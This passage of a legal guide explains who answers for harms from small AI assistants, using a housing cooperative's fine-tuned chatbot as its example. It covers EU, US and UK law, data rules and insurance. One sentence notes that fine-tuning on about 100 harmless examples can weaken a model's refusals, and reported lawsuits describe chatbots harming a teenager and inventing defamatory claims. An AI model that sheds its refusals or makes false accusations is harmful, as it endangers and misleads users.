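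| Days 2 to 4 | The volunteers ask the question 60 times with each component removed in turn | Volunteers | They ask it once and see nothing wrong |
| Day 5 | The board checks whether it has to report anything, and decides whether to tell the developer | Board | Nobody knows which law applies |
| Days 6 to 12 | The volunteers repair the assistant and retest it | Volunteers and administrator | The repair introduces another fault |
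| Day 14 | The board agrees to reopen the page and sends members a short account of what happened | Board | The account identifies the tenant |
| When the dispute ends | The cooperative deletes the copied logs | Volunteer | Everyone forgets about them |

On days 2 to 4, the complete assistant might give the wrong answer 12 times out of 60, while the version without the LoRA file never does. That would point to the fine-tuning. The volunteers then search the training data and find two old letters in which a previous administrator let particular tenants hold back rent during major building work, so the model had learned the permission without the circumstances. The volunteers have no reason to contact the developer of the original weights, since those don't show the fault, and they don't need to report to the data protection authority, since nobody's data has leaked.

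The volunteers could delete the two letters and train a new LoRA file, but they would have to repeat the full before-and-after test. Removing the file and relying on document search is quicker, because the administrator would only need to mark the answers to the 30 questions that tenants really ask and the 60 new attempts at the one that failed. Whether the cooperative owes the tenant compensation is a separate legal question.

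Nobody at the cooperative knew about the wrong answer for the first 40 of the 54 days between it and the reopening. The fault appears one time in five, so a volunteer who asked the model about withholding rent ten times a month would have had an 89% chance of catching it each month.

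## Who counts as responsible under European Union law

The tenant who held back her rent on the assistant's advice may want compensation from the cooperative. The European Union's new law on defective products covers AI, but it would probably give her nothing, because she lost only money. She would have to rely on her own country's contract or negligence law. The cooperative still has duties under several EU laws, which set different tests for who is responsible.

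### When fine-tuning creates a new model

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as Apertus, from an AI system, such as the cooperative's assistant, which combines a model with a prompt, document search and a web page. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, even if it charges nothing. An organisation is also a provider if it puts such a system into service under its own name, including for its own use. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the EU kept these definitions when it amended the law in July 2026.

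The universities that developed Apertus are the provider of the model. Hugging Face is not, because someone who uploads a model to another company's site remains its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), fine-tuning would make the cooperative the provider of a new model only if it significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than one third of the computing that went into training the original.

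For some large language models, the guidelines estimate this with the rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each training token. Suppose the volunteer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, which is probably more text than the cooperative's tenants have ever sent it:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The Apertus team trained its 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is one third of that, 2.4 × 10²³, or 500,000 times what the volunteer used. To reach it, the volunteer would have to train on about five trillion tokens. If a host cannot find or estimate the original figure for a model without systemic risk, it can use a threshold of 3.3 × 10²² instead, which is still about 70,000 times what the volunteer used.

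The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the European Commission enforces this part of the Act, so a small host can reasonably rely on the guidelines. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and its own training data, not the whole model.

However, a host can become the provider of a model without training anything. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution and use, whoever builds the model into a system there counts as its provider. Meta's terms for Llama 4 exclude people and companies based in the EU from the licence. A volunteer who ignored such terms could take on a developer's legal duties, in addition to using the model without a licence.

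The one-third test is a sensible way to decide who writes a model's documentation, but a poor way to judge whether a modified model is safe. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can seriously weaken a model's refusals, and it uses a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The original developer has no duty to document that damage, and neither does a modifier who stays below the threshold.

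### The cooperative as provider of its assistant

The cooperative is probably the provider of its assistant, because it assembled the system and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer. The Act's definition of putting a system into service does not mention commercial activity, so being run by volunteers is unlikely to change this. If the cooperative had bought a finished assistant from a supplier such as Hypha, the supplier would normally be the provider and the cooperative only the deployer. Tenants who use the assistant for their own affairs are neither providers nor deployers.

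Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The cooperative should be able to meet this requirement with one clear sentence at the top of the page. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's account of the Commission's final guidelines, if the assistant could also write to plumbers, it would need to tell them whom it was acting for.

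Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. Marking is harder for a small host, because a volunteer can't easily add a hidden mark to a few sentences about rent. Content that people consume immediately may be exempt if marking it is not technically feasible and they know that AI produced it. A button for saving conversations would help after an incident but might weaken the case for this exemption.

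Deployers have to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed if a publisher takes editorial responsibility for it. A newsroom such as Bajour could therefore avoid the label by having an editor check each text. Bajour is in Switzerland, but the Act also covers foreign providers and deployers when people use their system's output in the EU.

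The EU softened another duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy among staff and others who operate systems for them, which would include the cooperative's volunteers. Providers and deployers don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. An afternoon spent teaching the volunteers how the assistant works and how to switch it off would probably be a good start.

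### How a new use changes the cooperative's duties

The duties become much heavier if the assistant is put to a high-risk use. High-risk uses include choosing job candidates (for example, ranking applicants for the administrator's job), assessing people's creditworthiness, and deciding on a public authority's behalf who qualifies for essential help, such as housing assistance. Explaining the rulebook is not listed as high-risk.

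Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. A charity that rents a general chatbot and starts scoring job applicants with it could take on a provider's duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical documentation.

What counts as a system's purpose depends partly on how its provider describes it. According to Mayer Brown, under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not exclude high-risk uses. The cooperative should therefore describe its assistant as a tool for explaining rent, repairs and debt procedures. It should also rule out using the assistant to choose staff or assess credit, and the board would have to enforce that rule.

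Under the draft, a small change in a system's task can affect whether it is high-risk. A system that writes a job description from qualifications a person chose could be exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications would be high-risk. Pointing an employee to relevant records might count as preparation for a decision, but recommending a particular candidate would not.

### Limits of the open-source exemptions

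Publishing the assistant under an open-source licence would not free the cooperative from the duties it is most likely to have. The Act does not apply to open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. The assistant is subject to transparency duties because it talks to people, so the Act would still apply, including its mild duty on AI literacy.

A separate exemption frees developers of open-source general-purpose models without systemic risk from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for people who build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A host that chooses an open-source model may therefore have less right to information from the model's developer.

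To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model, and the licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model for free. A licence that limits the number of users does not qualify. This excludes Llama's licence, although no charity would reach its limit of 700 million users a month. The European Commission also treats collecting personal data in return for access much like charging for it, unless the developer uses the data only for security. Apertus's exemption could therefore be in doubt, because its download form shares users' email addresses with the developers. This probably matters little to hosts, because the developers publish far more documentation than most.

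If a developer breaks the rules, the cooperative can complain to the EU's AI Office. The cooperative itself would normally answer to its national authority, so a fault in both the weights and the prompt could involve two regulators.

### The new bans and the amended dates

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added the ban. The ban covers systems built to produce such material. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures.

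The ban is unlikely to affect a housing assistant that produces only text, but it might affect a library that lets visitors use an open-weight image model. If a volunteer's fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals and the library adds no filter, the library could break the ban as a provider without intending to. It would break the ban as a deployer only if it used the system for the purpose of making such images. The safeguards the legislators suggest include training a model to refuse and filtering its output, and what is reasonable depends on the system and how its provider releases it.

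| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, with two more years for models already on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, labelling deepfakes, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans, and machine-readable marking for systems on the market before August 2026 |
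| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products supplied from that day |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

### Liability without fault

Most of these rules set duties for organisations without establishing who must compensate an injured person. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, meaning they must pay even if they took every care. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on someone's laptop or over the internet, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

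The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed a one-day gap that the original text left between the old law and the new. An assistant put into service in the summer stays under the old law for now. But Jones Day (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update could bring it under the new one, so adding a new LoRA file may change which law applies.

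A modification is substantial if product safety rules classify it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, it must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must increase or alter the danger. The amount of computing power used is irrelevant, so fine-tuning that uses 500,000 times less than the AI Act's threshold could still count if it makes the assistant more dangerous.

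Someone who makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the product also becomes a manufacturer. Whether fine-tuning an open-weight model happens outside the developer's control is less clear. Control includes authorising or consenting to a modification, and an open-source licence authorises everyone to make changes. A developer would reply that it never approved this particular change. The licence argument would help the cooperative little, because it is the manufacturer of the assistant it assembled either way.

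### Whether member fees make the service commercial

The directive applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying them free of charge. It specifically excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside such activity. In the recitals, the explanatory introduction to the law, the European Parliament and Council state that non-profit supply of such software is in principle not commercial, though it can be. They don't discuss membership fees.

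The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, generally treats occasional supply by charities and hobbyists as non-commercial, but the classification depends on how regularly a body supplies a product and what it intends. The following readings are therefore educated guesses.

| Who runs the assistant | Who pays for it | Is it commercial? |
|---|---|---|
| Housing cooperative | Tenants, through their rent | Probably, since it helps run a business of letting homes |
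| Association that offers it only to paying members | Members, through an annual fee | Quite possibly, because the fee partly buys the service |
| Charity with a public contract to give advice | Taxpayers | Possibly, since the recitals treat some publicly funded services as economic |
| Volunteers who let anyone use it | The volunteers themselves | Probably not |

The recitals also treat free software as commercial if its supplier asks for personal data in return and uses it for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. A volunteer group that required users to let it train on their conversations might therefore lose its protection even if it charged them nothing.

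### Whether a wrong answer is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, information is not a product, and the directive does not cover the content of files such as e-books. A chatbot's answer is information, but software produces it, and the directive does not specify how to treat such an answer.

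The best precedent for the cooperative is a 2021 Court of Justice ruling under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A cooperative could argue that false text on a screen should be treated the same way as false text in print.

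But nobody wrote the assistant's answer in advance. The recitals state that software can cause damage when it runs, and that manufacturers are responsible if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Bringing AI systems under the directive would achieve very little for chatbots if their answers never counted. This seems the better argument when an assistant invents dangerous advice, but when it accurately quotes an outdated page of the rulebook, the error looks much more like ordinary misinformation.

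Suppose a tenant asks how to remove mould, and the assistant tells her to mix bleach with vinegar. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages her lungs. The directive covers personal injury, so she would have a claim if a court accepted that the answer was a defect and the assistant was commercial. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. The tenant who fell into arrears would therefore probably lose, even if the court decided every other question in her favour.

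### Proving a claim and choosing whom to sue

The tenant with the lung injury would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court could order the cooperative to hand over evidence such as the prompt, logs and test results, and would presume a defect if the cooperative refused. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, she would only have to show that a defect or its link to her injury was likely. She would not need to explain how the model works or which part of the assistant failed.

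The cooperative can't avoid this liability by putting a disclaimer on the chat page or blaming the developer. A manufacturer is also liable for defective parts that it builds into its product, so a small host can be strictly liable for training it had no part in. If the original weights were defective and their developer supplied them commercially, the tenant could claim the full amount from either the developer or the cooperative. If a university released the weights as free software outside any commercial activity, she could claim only from the cooperative. The indemnity in Apertus's 2025 terms also shifted costs onto the host.

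The directive defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person. A registered cooperative is a legal person, but an informal group of volunteers may not be, so a tenant's lawyer might pursue the members who built the assistant. Registering as an association may be worth the trouble for such a group.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Jones Day lists Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania and Croatia among those that had published draft laws by June, but a draft is only an early step. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Austria's justice ministry published its draft on 23 October and closed the consultation on 12 November, but the government had not yet put a bill to parliament. Austria is therefore very likely to miss the deadline.

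A delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private organisation. Until Austria acts, a tenant there would have to use existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A cooperative that launches an assistant in December should check its own country's law, because the same rules may not apply everywhere on the same day.

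The EU had also planned a directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the Parliament were still divided over reviving AI liability rules in late October. For now, the tenant with the arrears has to rely on national law.

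### Tenants' data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the cooperative is the controller of its tenants' questions, the logs and the letters in the fine-tuning data. The cloud company is normally a processor, which means it handles data on the cooperative's instructions. The two need a written contract. A volunteer working for the cooperative does not usually become a controller, but might if he used the logs for his own project.

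The cooperative needs a lawful reason for each use of personal data. Tenants wrote their letters to sort out rent and repairs, and few would have expected a volunteer to train a model on them. Before training starts, the board should decide whether the new use is allowed, tell tenants about it, and remove names and medical details wherever possible. If the assistant's use of data could put people at high risk, the cooperative must also assess the impact of that use beforehand.

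Tenants can ask for a copy of their data, a correction or, in many cases, deletion. To delete a letter fully, the cooperative would also have to retrain its LoRA file without it. If the original weights produce a false claim about a neighbour, the cooperative can at least filter out her name. It has to take her complaint seriously even though she isn't a member.

A developer cannot make a host solely responsible for data in the weights just by calling the host an independent controller in the licence. Controllership depends on who actually made the decisions, and the developer chose the training data. The host also has some responsibility. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised organisations that deploy a model to make an appropriate assessment of whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully. For a volunteer,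 this probably means reading the developer's training data summary and keeping a note of its contents.

The GDPR also fills a gap in the product rules. If someone stole the logs because the cooperative had left its server unsecured, tenants could seek compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The cooperative would be liable unless it could show that it was in no way responsible.

### The Digital Services Act and small hosts

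The Digital Services Act limits the liability of organisations that store other people's content. A Mastodon administrator, for example, is generally not liable for a member's illegal post unless they know about it and fail to act quickly. This protection covers information that users supply, so it would apply to tenants' posts on a cooperative's message board. It probably would not apply to answers from the cooperative's AI assistant, because the cooperative's own system generates those.

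The Act exempts small firms from most of its extra rules for online platforms, such as running a formal complaints system. To qualify, a firm must have fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. With 300 members paying €700 a month, the housing cooperative would take in about €2.5 million a year, so it would qualify even if its buildings were worth far more than €10 million.

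A small host still has basic duties if it stores users' content. It needs a contact point, clear terms and a way for people to report illegal material, and it must usually give reasons when it removes something. The Act covers services normally provided for remuneration, so a server that nobody pays for may fall outside it. It is unclear whether the Act covers servers that run on donations.

### Who answers for what

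| Matter | Who answers for it | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training data summary for the original model | Developer | AI Act |
| Loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning | Nobody specifically, unless it leads to harm or breaks another rule | None |
| Telling tenants they are talking to AI, and marking its text | Cooperative, as provider of the assistant | AI Act |
| Ranking job applicants with the assistant | Cooperative, as provider and deployer of a high-risk system | AI Act, from December 2027 |
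| Injury from a dangerous answer | Cooperative, if the assistant is commercial and the answer counts as a defect; also the developer, if it supplied faulty weights commercially | Product Liability Directive, once in national law |
| Money lost through wrong advice about rent | Cooperative, if the tenant can prove her case | National contract or negligence law |
| Tenants' questions, logs and letters | Cooperative, with the cloud company as processor | GDPR |
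| Personal data in the original weights | Developer for the training, cooperative for its own use of the model | GDPR |
| An illegal post on the tenants' message board | The person who wrote it, and the cooperative if it knows and does nothing | National law, with the Digital Services Act limiting the cooperative's liability |

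## Who can be sued or penalised in the United States and United Kingdom

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general AI law like the EU's. If the tenant who held back her rent lived in Ohio or Leeds, she would depend mostly on her agreement with the cooperative and on tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one person must compensate another for harm. Penalties come from separate statutes, most of which legislators wrote with bigger organisations in mind.

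### Negligence and product liability in American law

A negligence claim is about how someone behaved, and any party in the chain could have been careless. The developer might have released the model's weights knowing that the model gave dangerous advice. The volunteer might have trained the model on letters he never read, and the cooperative might have launched it without testing it on any questions about eviction.

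Most American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. One exception is negligent misrepresentation, which covers people who, in the course of business, carelessly give false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. A landlord that tells tenants about rent fits this description quite well, but a developer that has never heard of the cooperative does not.

Product liability depends on the condition of the product. As in the EU, strict liability falls on commercial suppliers and rarely covers purely financial loss, so it might help the tenant with the lung injury but not the one in arrears. The traditional examples of products are objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is also a product.

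### What the Garcia ruling decided

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused the boy's death.

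Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, so the judge separated the app's design from its conversations and allowed Garcia's product claims as far as they arose from defects in the design. Garcia had alleged defects such as the app's failure to check users' ages, its characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering, and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content.

This distinction is hard to maintain for a language model, because every sentence it produces depends on design choices such as the training data and the prompt. But it does show how a lawyer would argue a case against a small host, by focusing on the missing guard model or the lack of a button for reaching the administrator much more than on the dangerous cleaning tip itself.

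The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google's cloud computers were essential to running it. These allegations were enough for the claim to proceed, but the judge added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. Google denied making any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

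Developers of open-weight models supply the weights that a host runs, and these look more like a component than published research does. But the developer takes no part in building the weights into the host's assistant, so a claimant would probably have to prove that they were defective on their own. That would be difficult if the fault appeared only after a volunteer fine-tuned the model.

The company that rents out the server faces less legal risk. The judge contrasted the tailored help that Google allegedly gave with routine services open to anyone, and renting a GPU to a housing cooperative is a routine service. Volunteers who publish a LoRA file for free are not obviously commercial sellers, although someone could still sue them for negligence. In GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that liability will generally fall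 on whoever deploys a model, but that much depends on any fine-tuning.

On negligence, the judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A host can control such a risk at any time by switching its assistant off. A developer has most of its control before it releases the weights, so a claim against it would probably focus on how it trained and tested them.

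No higher court has reviewed this reasoning, and other courts can adopt or ignore it. National Law Review notes that the judge refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025. The parties settled in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, and that the terms were not available. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* argues that the heartbreaking facts and the unfamiliar technology confused the judge.

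### Later cases, and why complaints matter

More cases followed in 2026, mostly against large companies. In February a California judge grouped lawsuits against OpenAI for joint handling under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, but that decision was about overlap with the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a claim over a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

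Wrong advice has also led to a lawsuit. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Unlike the tenant in arrears, he has a physical injury to claim for.

The ruling most relevant to a small host is *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a defamation case. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements generated by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google argued that he had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people or "actual malice". Public figures have to prove actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The court rejected all three arguments in July 2026 and let the case proceed.

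Google's lawyers had received two written notices from Starbuck before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams held that ignoring such notices could be evidence of actual malice. Google also relied on its warnings that answers may be wrong, but Adams would not consider their effect without evidence of who had seen them. A Georgia court accepted a similar defence in an earlier case, Walters v. OpenAI, but only after evidence showed that the user had received the warnings and that nobody at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer.

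Adams applied a lenient standard. At this stage, a Delaware plaintiff only has to show that success is possible. Part of Starbuck's case rests on the chatbot's statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. That part may fail, because a chatbot would not normally have access to such a figure.

The cooperative's neighbour would have an easier task than Starbuck because private individuals can generally win a defamation case by proving negligence. If she wrote to say that the assistant was calling her a thief, and her letter sat unread for a month while tenants kept getting the same answer, that would be the best evidence against the cooperative. Recording and answering complaints takes almost no time or money and probably protects a small host more than a longer disclaimer would.

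### Whether Section 230 covers text a model writes

Section 230, a federal law of 1996, is why Americans who run message boards are rarely liable for other people's posts. It bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the law does not protect a provider for content it helped to create. Many courts ask whether the provider "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful.

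The Roommates.com housing case shows how the test works. Section 230 protected the site when people described the flatmate they wanted in a blank box, even if those descriptions helped people discriminate. It did not protect a search system that the site had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. An assistant that a cooperative had set up to rank applicants by religion would resemble the search system much more than the blank box.

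Some people think Section 230 doesn't cover chatbots because the model composes its own sentences. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees that it would not protect the company behind a chatbot, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, by a lawyer for Starbuck, argues that immunity should fail if the plaintiff can prove that a false claim did not exist anywhere before the chatbot made it.

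The argument for immunity is that a chatbot writes nothing until a user asks, and draws on text that other people wrote. The Congressional Research Service compares chatbots with search engines in this respect. Two courts protected search engines whose suggested search terms linked people's names with embarrassing words, because the suggestions only reflected connections that other users and websites had already made. A language model also predicts likely words from other people's text. But a chatbot can invent an accusation of a specific crime, along with the date and the newspaper that supposedly reported it, while a three-word search suggestion seldom accuses anyone of a specific crime.

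Most of the lawyers quoted find the case against immunity stronger, and some companies have acted as if they agree. Character.AI had not used Section 230 in its defence when Fortune (2025) looked at the Garcia case, and Google did not raise it against Starbuck. This is weak evidence, since lawyers also leave out arguments for tactical reasons. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that courts have recently become more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case.

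The housing cooperative would have a weaker argument than OpenAI. Its assistant answers from the cooperative's own rulebook and was fine-tuned on the cooperative's letters, so there is hardly anyone else to blame.

A cooperative faces less legal risk from its message board. In Ryan v. X Corp., a federal court in California found that a site did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. The same court has suggested in two cases against Meta that using AI to improve or rewrite advertisements might fall outside the protection. A cooperative can therefore probably let a guard model hide abusive posts, but letting the assistant summarise a quarrel between neighbours could be riskier.

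### State laws that reach a small host

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to anyone who makes such a chatbot available to people in the state. It has no minimum size and no exemption for nonprofits, so whether it covers a small host depends on what the chatbot does. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and it excludes bots used only for customer service or an organisation's operations.

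| State law | Whom it covers | Would it reach a small host? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone offering a companion chatbot | Yes, if the chatbot offers friendship or emotional support; probably not for questions about rent |
| Illinois, 2025 law on AI therapy | Anyone offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional | Yes, if a charity presents its chatbot as therapy |
| Consumer protection laws in most states | Businesses that deceive or treat customers unfairly | Possibly, if the host charges for its service or rents out homes |
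| Frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers | No |

A charity that built a chatbot for lonely pensioners could easily come under the California law. It would have to tell users that they were talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. A group with no night staff could probably write the procedure quickly but would find it much harder to follow overnight. The charity would have further duties if it knew that a user was a child, and from July 2027 it would also have to send the state a yearly report. Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

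The Illinois law on therapy allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It exempts peer support, as well as self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so whether it covers a chatbot depends heavily on how the chatbot's page describes it. Garcia's complaint made a similar point under Florida's consumer protection law, citing characters on the app that had labels such as "Psychologist" and many that told users they were real people.

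A small community organisation doesn't need a nonprofit exemption from the frontier-model laws. The heaviest duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the volunteer's fine-tuning uses far less computing power than California's threshold.

### What protects the volunteers

Incorporation makes the cooperative a separate legal person, so its members don't normally have to pay its debts. Courts set this protection aside only in cases of abuse, such as using a company to commit fraud. But people can still be liable for their own carelessness. Garcia sued the two founders of Character Technologies as well as the company, and the judge declined to dismiss them from the case at that stage.

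The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, a federal law, fills part of this gap. It protects unpaid volunteers from having to pay for harm they cause by ordinary negligence while doing their job for a nonprofit. Directors who serve without pay count as volunteers. The exceptions matter more than usual for a group that runs AI:

- The Act does not protect volunteers who cause harm through gross negligence, recklessness or "conscious, flagrant indifference" to someone's rights or safety. A volunteer who knew that the assistant gave wrong advice about eviction and left it running might lose protection.
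- It does not protect misconduct that a court has found to violate civil rights law, which could include housing discrimination.
- Volunteers can receive no more than $500 a year in place of pay, apart from reasonable expenses. A cooperative that thanked its volunteer with $50 off the monthly rent would be giving $600.
- The organisation itself stays liable, and may sue its own volunteer.

The Act covers charities with the usual federal tax exemption, and other nonprofits run for public benefit and mainly for purposes such as welfare or education. A cooperative that provides cheap homes for poor families may qualify, but one that only manages a building for its shareholders may not, and its volunteers would then have to rely on state law, which varies. The board should find out whether the Act covers its organisation before coding starts.

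Insurance is the remaining protection, and it has become less certain. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. A narrower one applies only to the part of the policy that includes defamation. By July, Claims Journal was reporting that insurers' interest in AI exclusions was growing.

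It is unclear how many insurers that specialise in nonprofits have added these exclusions. A board can check its own policy by asking the insurer in writing whether it covers harm from a chatbot the group runs itself, and asking again at every renewal. Even a policy without the exclusion might not help with the tenant's arrears, because general liability insurance doesn't usually cover financial loss from bad advice. The cooperative would need professional liability cover for that, which might have its own conditions about AI.

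### The British forum that announced its own closure

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act applies to services of any size that let users share content with one another. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it, deal with complaints and keep records. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

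In December 2024 the administrator of LFGSS, a London forum for fixed-gear and single-speed cyclists, announced that the forum would close the day before these duties took effect in March 2025. The administrator, who uses the name Velocio, also ran about 300 smaller communities and planned to delete their servers too. Computing's *Online Safety Act's obligations spark concern among small site owners* reports that LFGSS had around 50,000 monthly users and ran on donations of a few hundred pounds a month. Velocio expected the legal and technical work to cost tens of thousands, and thought the personal liability was too high. At £300 a month, donations would take more than five years to reach £20,000.

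Critics of the Act took up the case at once. Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum* presented it as proof that small sites would fail under rules meant for large technology companies. LFGSS apparently survived after other members offered to take it on. Ofcom responds to such fears that the duties are proportionate, so a small forum with few risks has much less to do than Facebook.

A cycling forum was unlikely to be fined £18 million, and Ofcom's guidance would have let it complete a fairly short risk assessment. But the Act does not exempt small forums, and it is hard to rely on the word "proportionate" when one person would be responsible for getting it wrong. Velocio was deciding before anyone had seen how Ofcom would enforce the Act.

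Ofcom's first investigation under the Act suggests that the regulator pursues serious cases. In May 2026 it fined the provider of an online suicide forum that coroners had linked to several deaths £950,000, according to Hogarth, Dias and Susskind (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* found that the provider had failed to carry out a proper risk assessment or take proportionate measures. The provider had also pinned or reposted some of the harmful material itself. A volunteer who makes an honest attempt at the paperwork is in a very different position, although one case can't show how Ofcom would treat a small host that ignored the Act.

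### How the Act treats a small chatbot

Parliament designed the Act mainly for posts and searches, so its treatment of chatbots depends on how people use them. If the cooperative's tenants could post the assistant's answers to a shared page, the Act would cover that page like any other forum. An assistant that searches several websites may count as a search service, but one that looks up answers only in the cooperative's own rulebook probably doesn't. Separate rules apply to services that can generate pornography.

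A private conversation between one tenant and the assistant therefore mostly fell outside the original Act. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Before launching, a British host should check how far that change has progressed. Whatever it finds, it would do well to write a risk assessment, perhaps two pages for a text assistant that discusses rent.

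None of this would compensate the tenant. Wrong advice about rent isn't illegal content, and Ofcom does not award damages to individuals.

### What the wrongly advised tenant could recover

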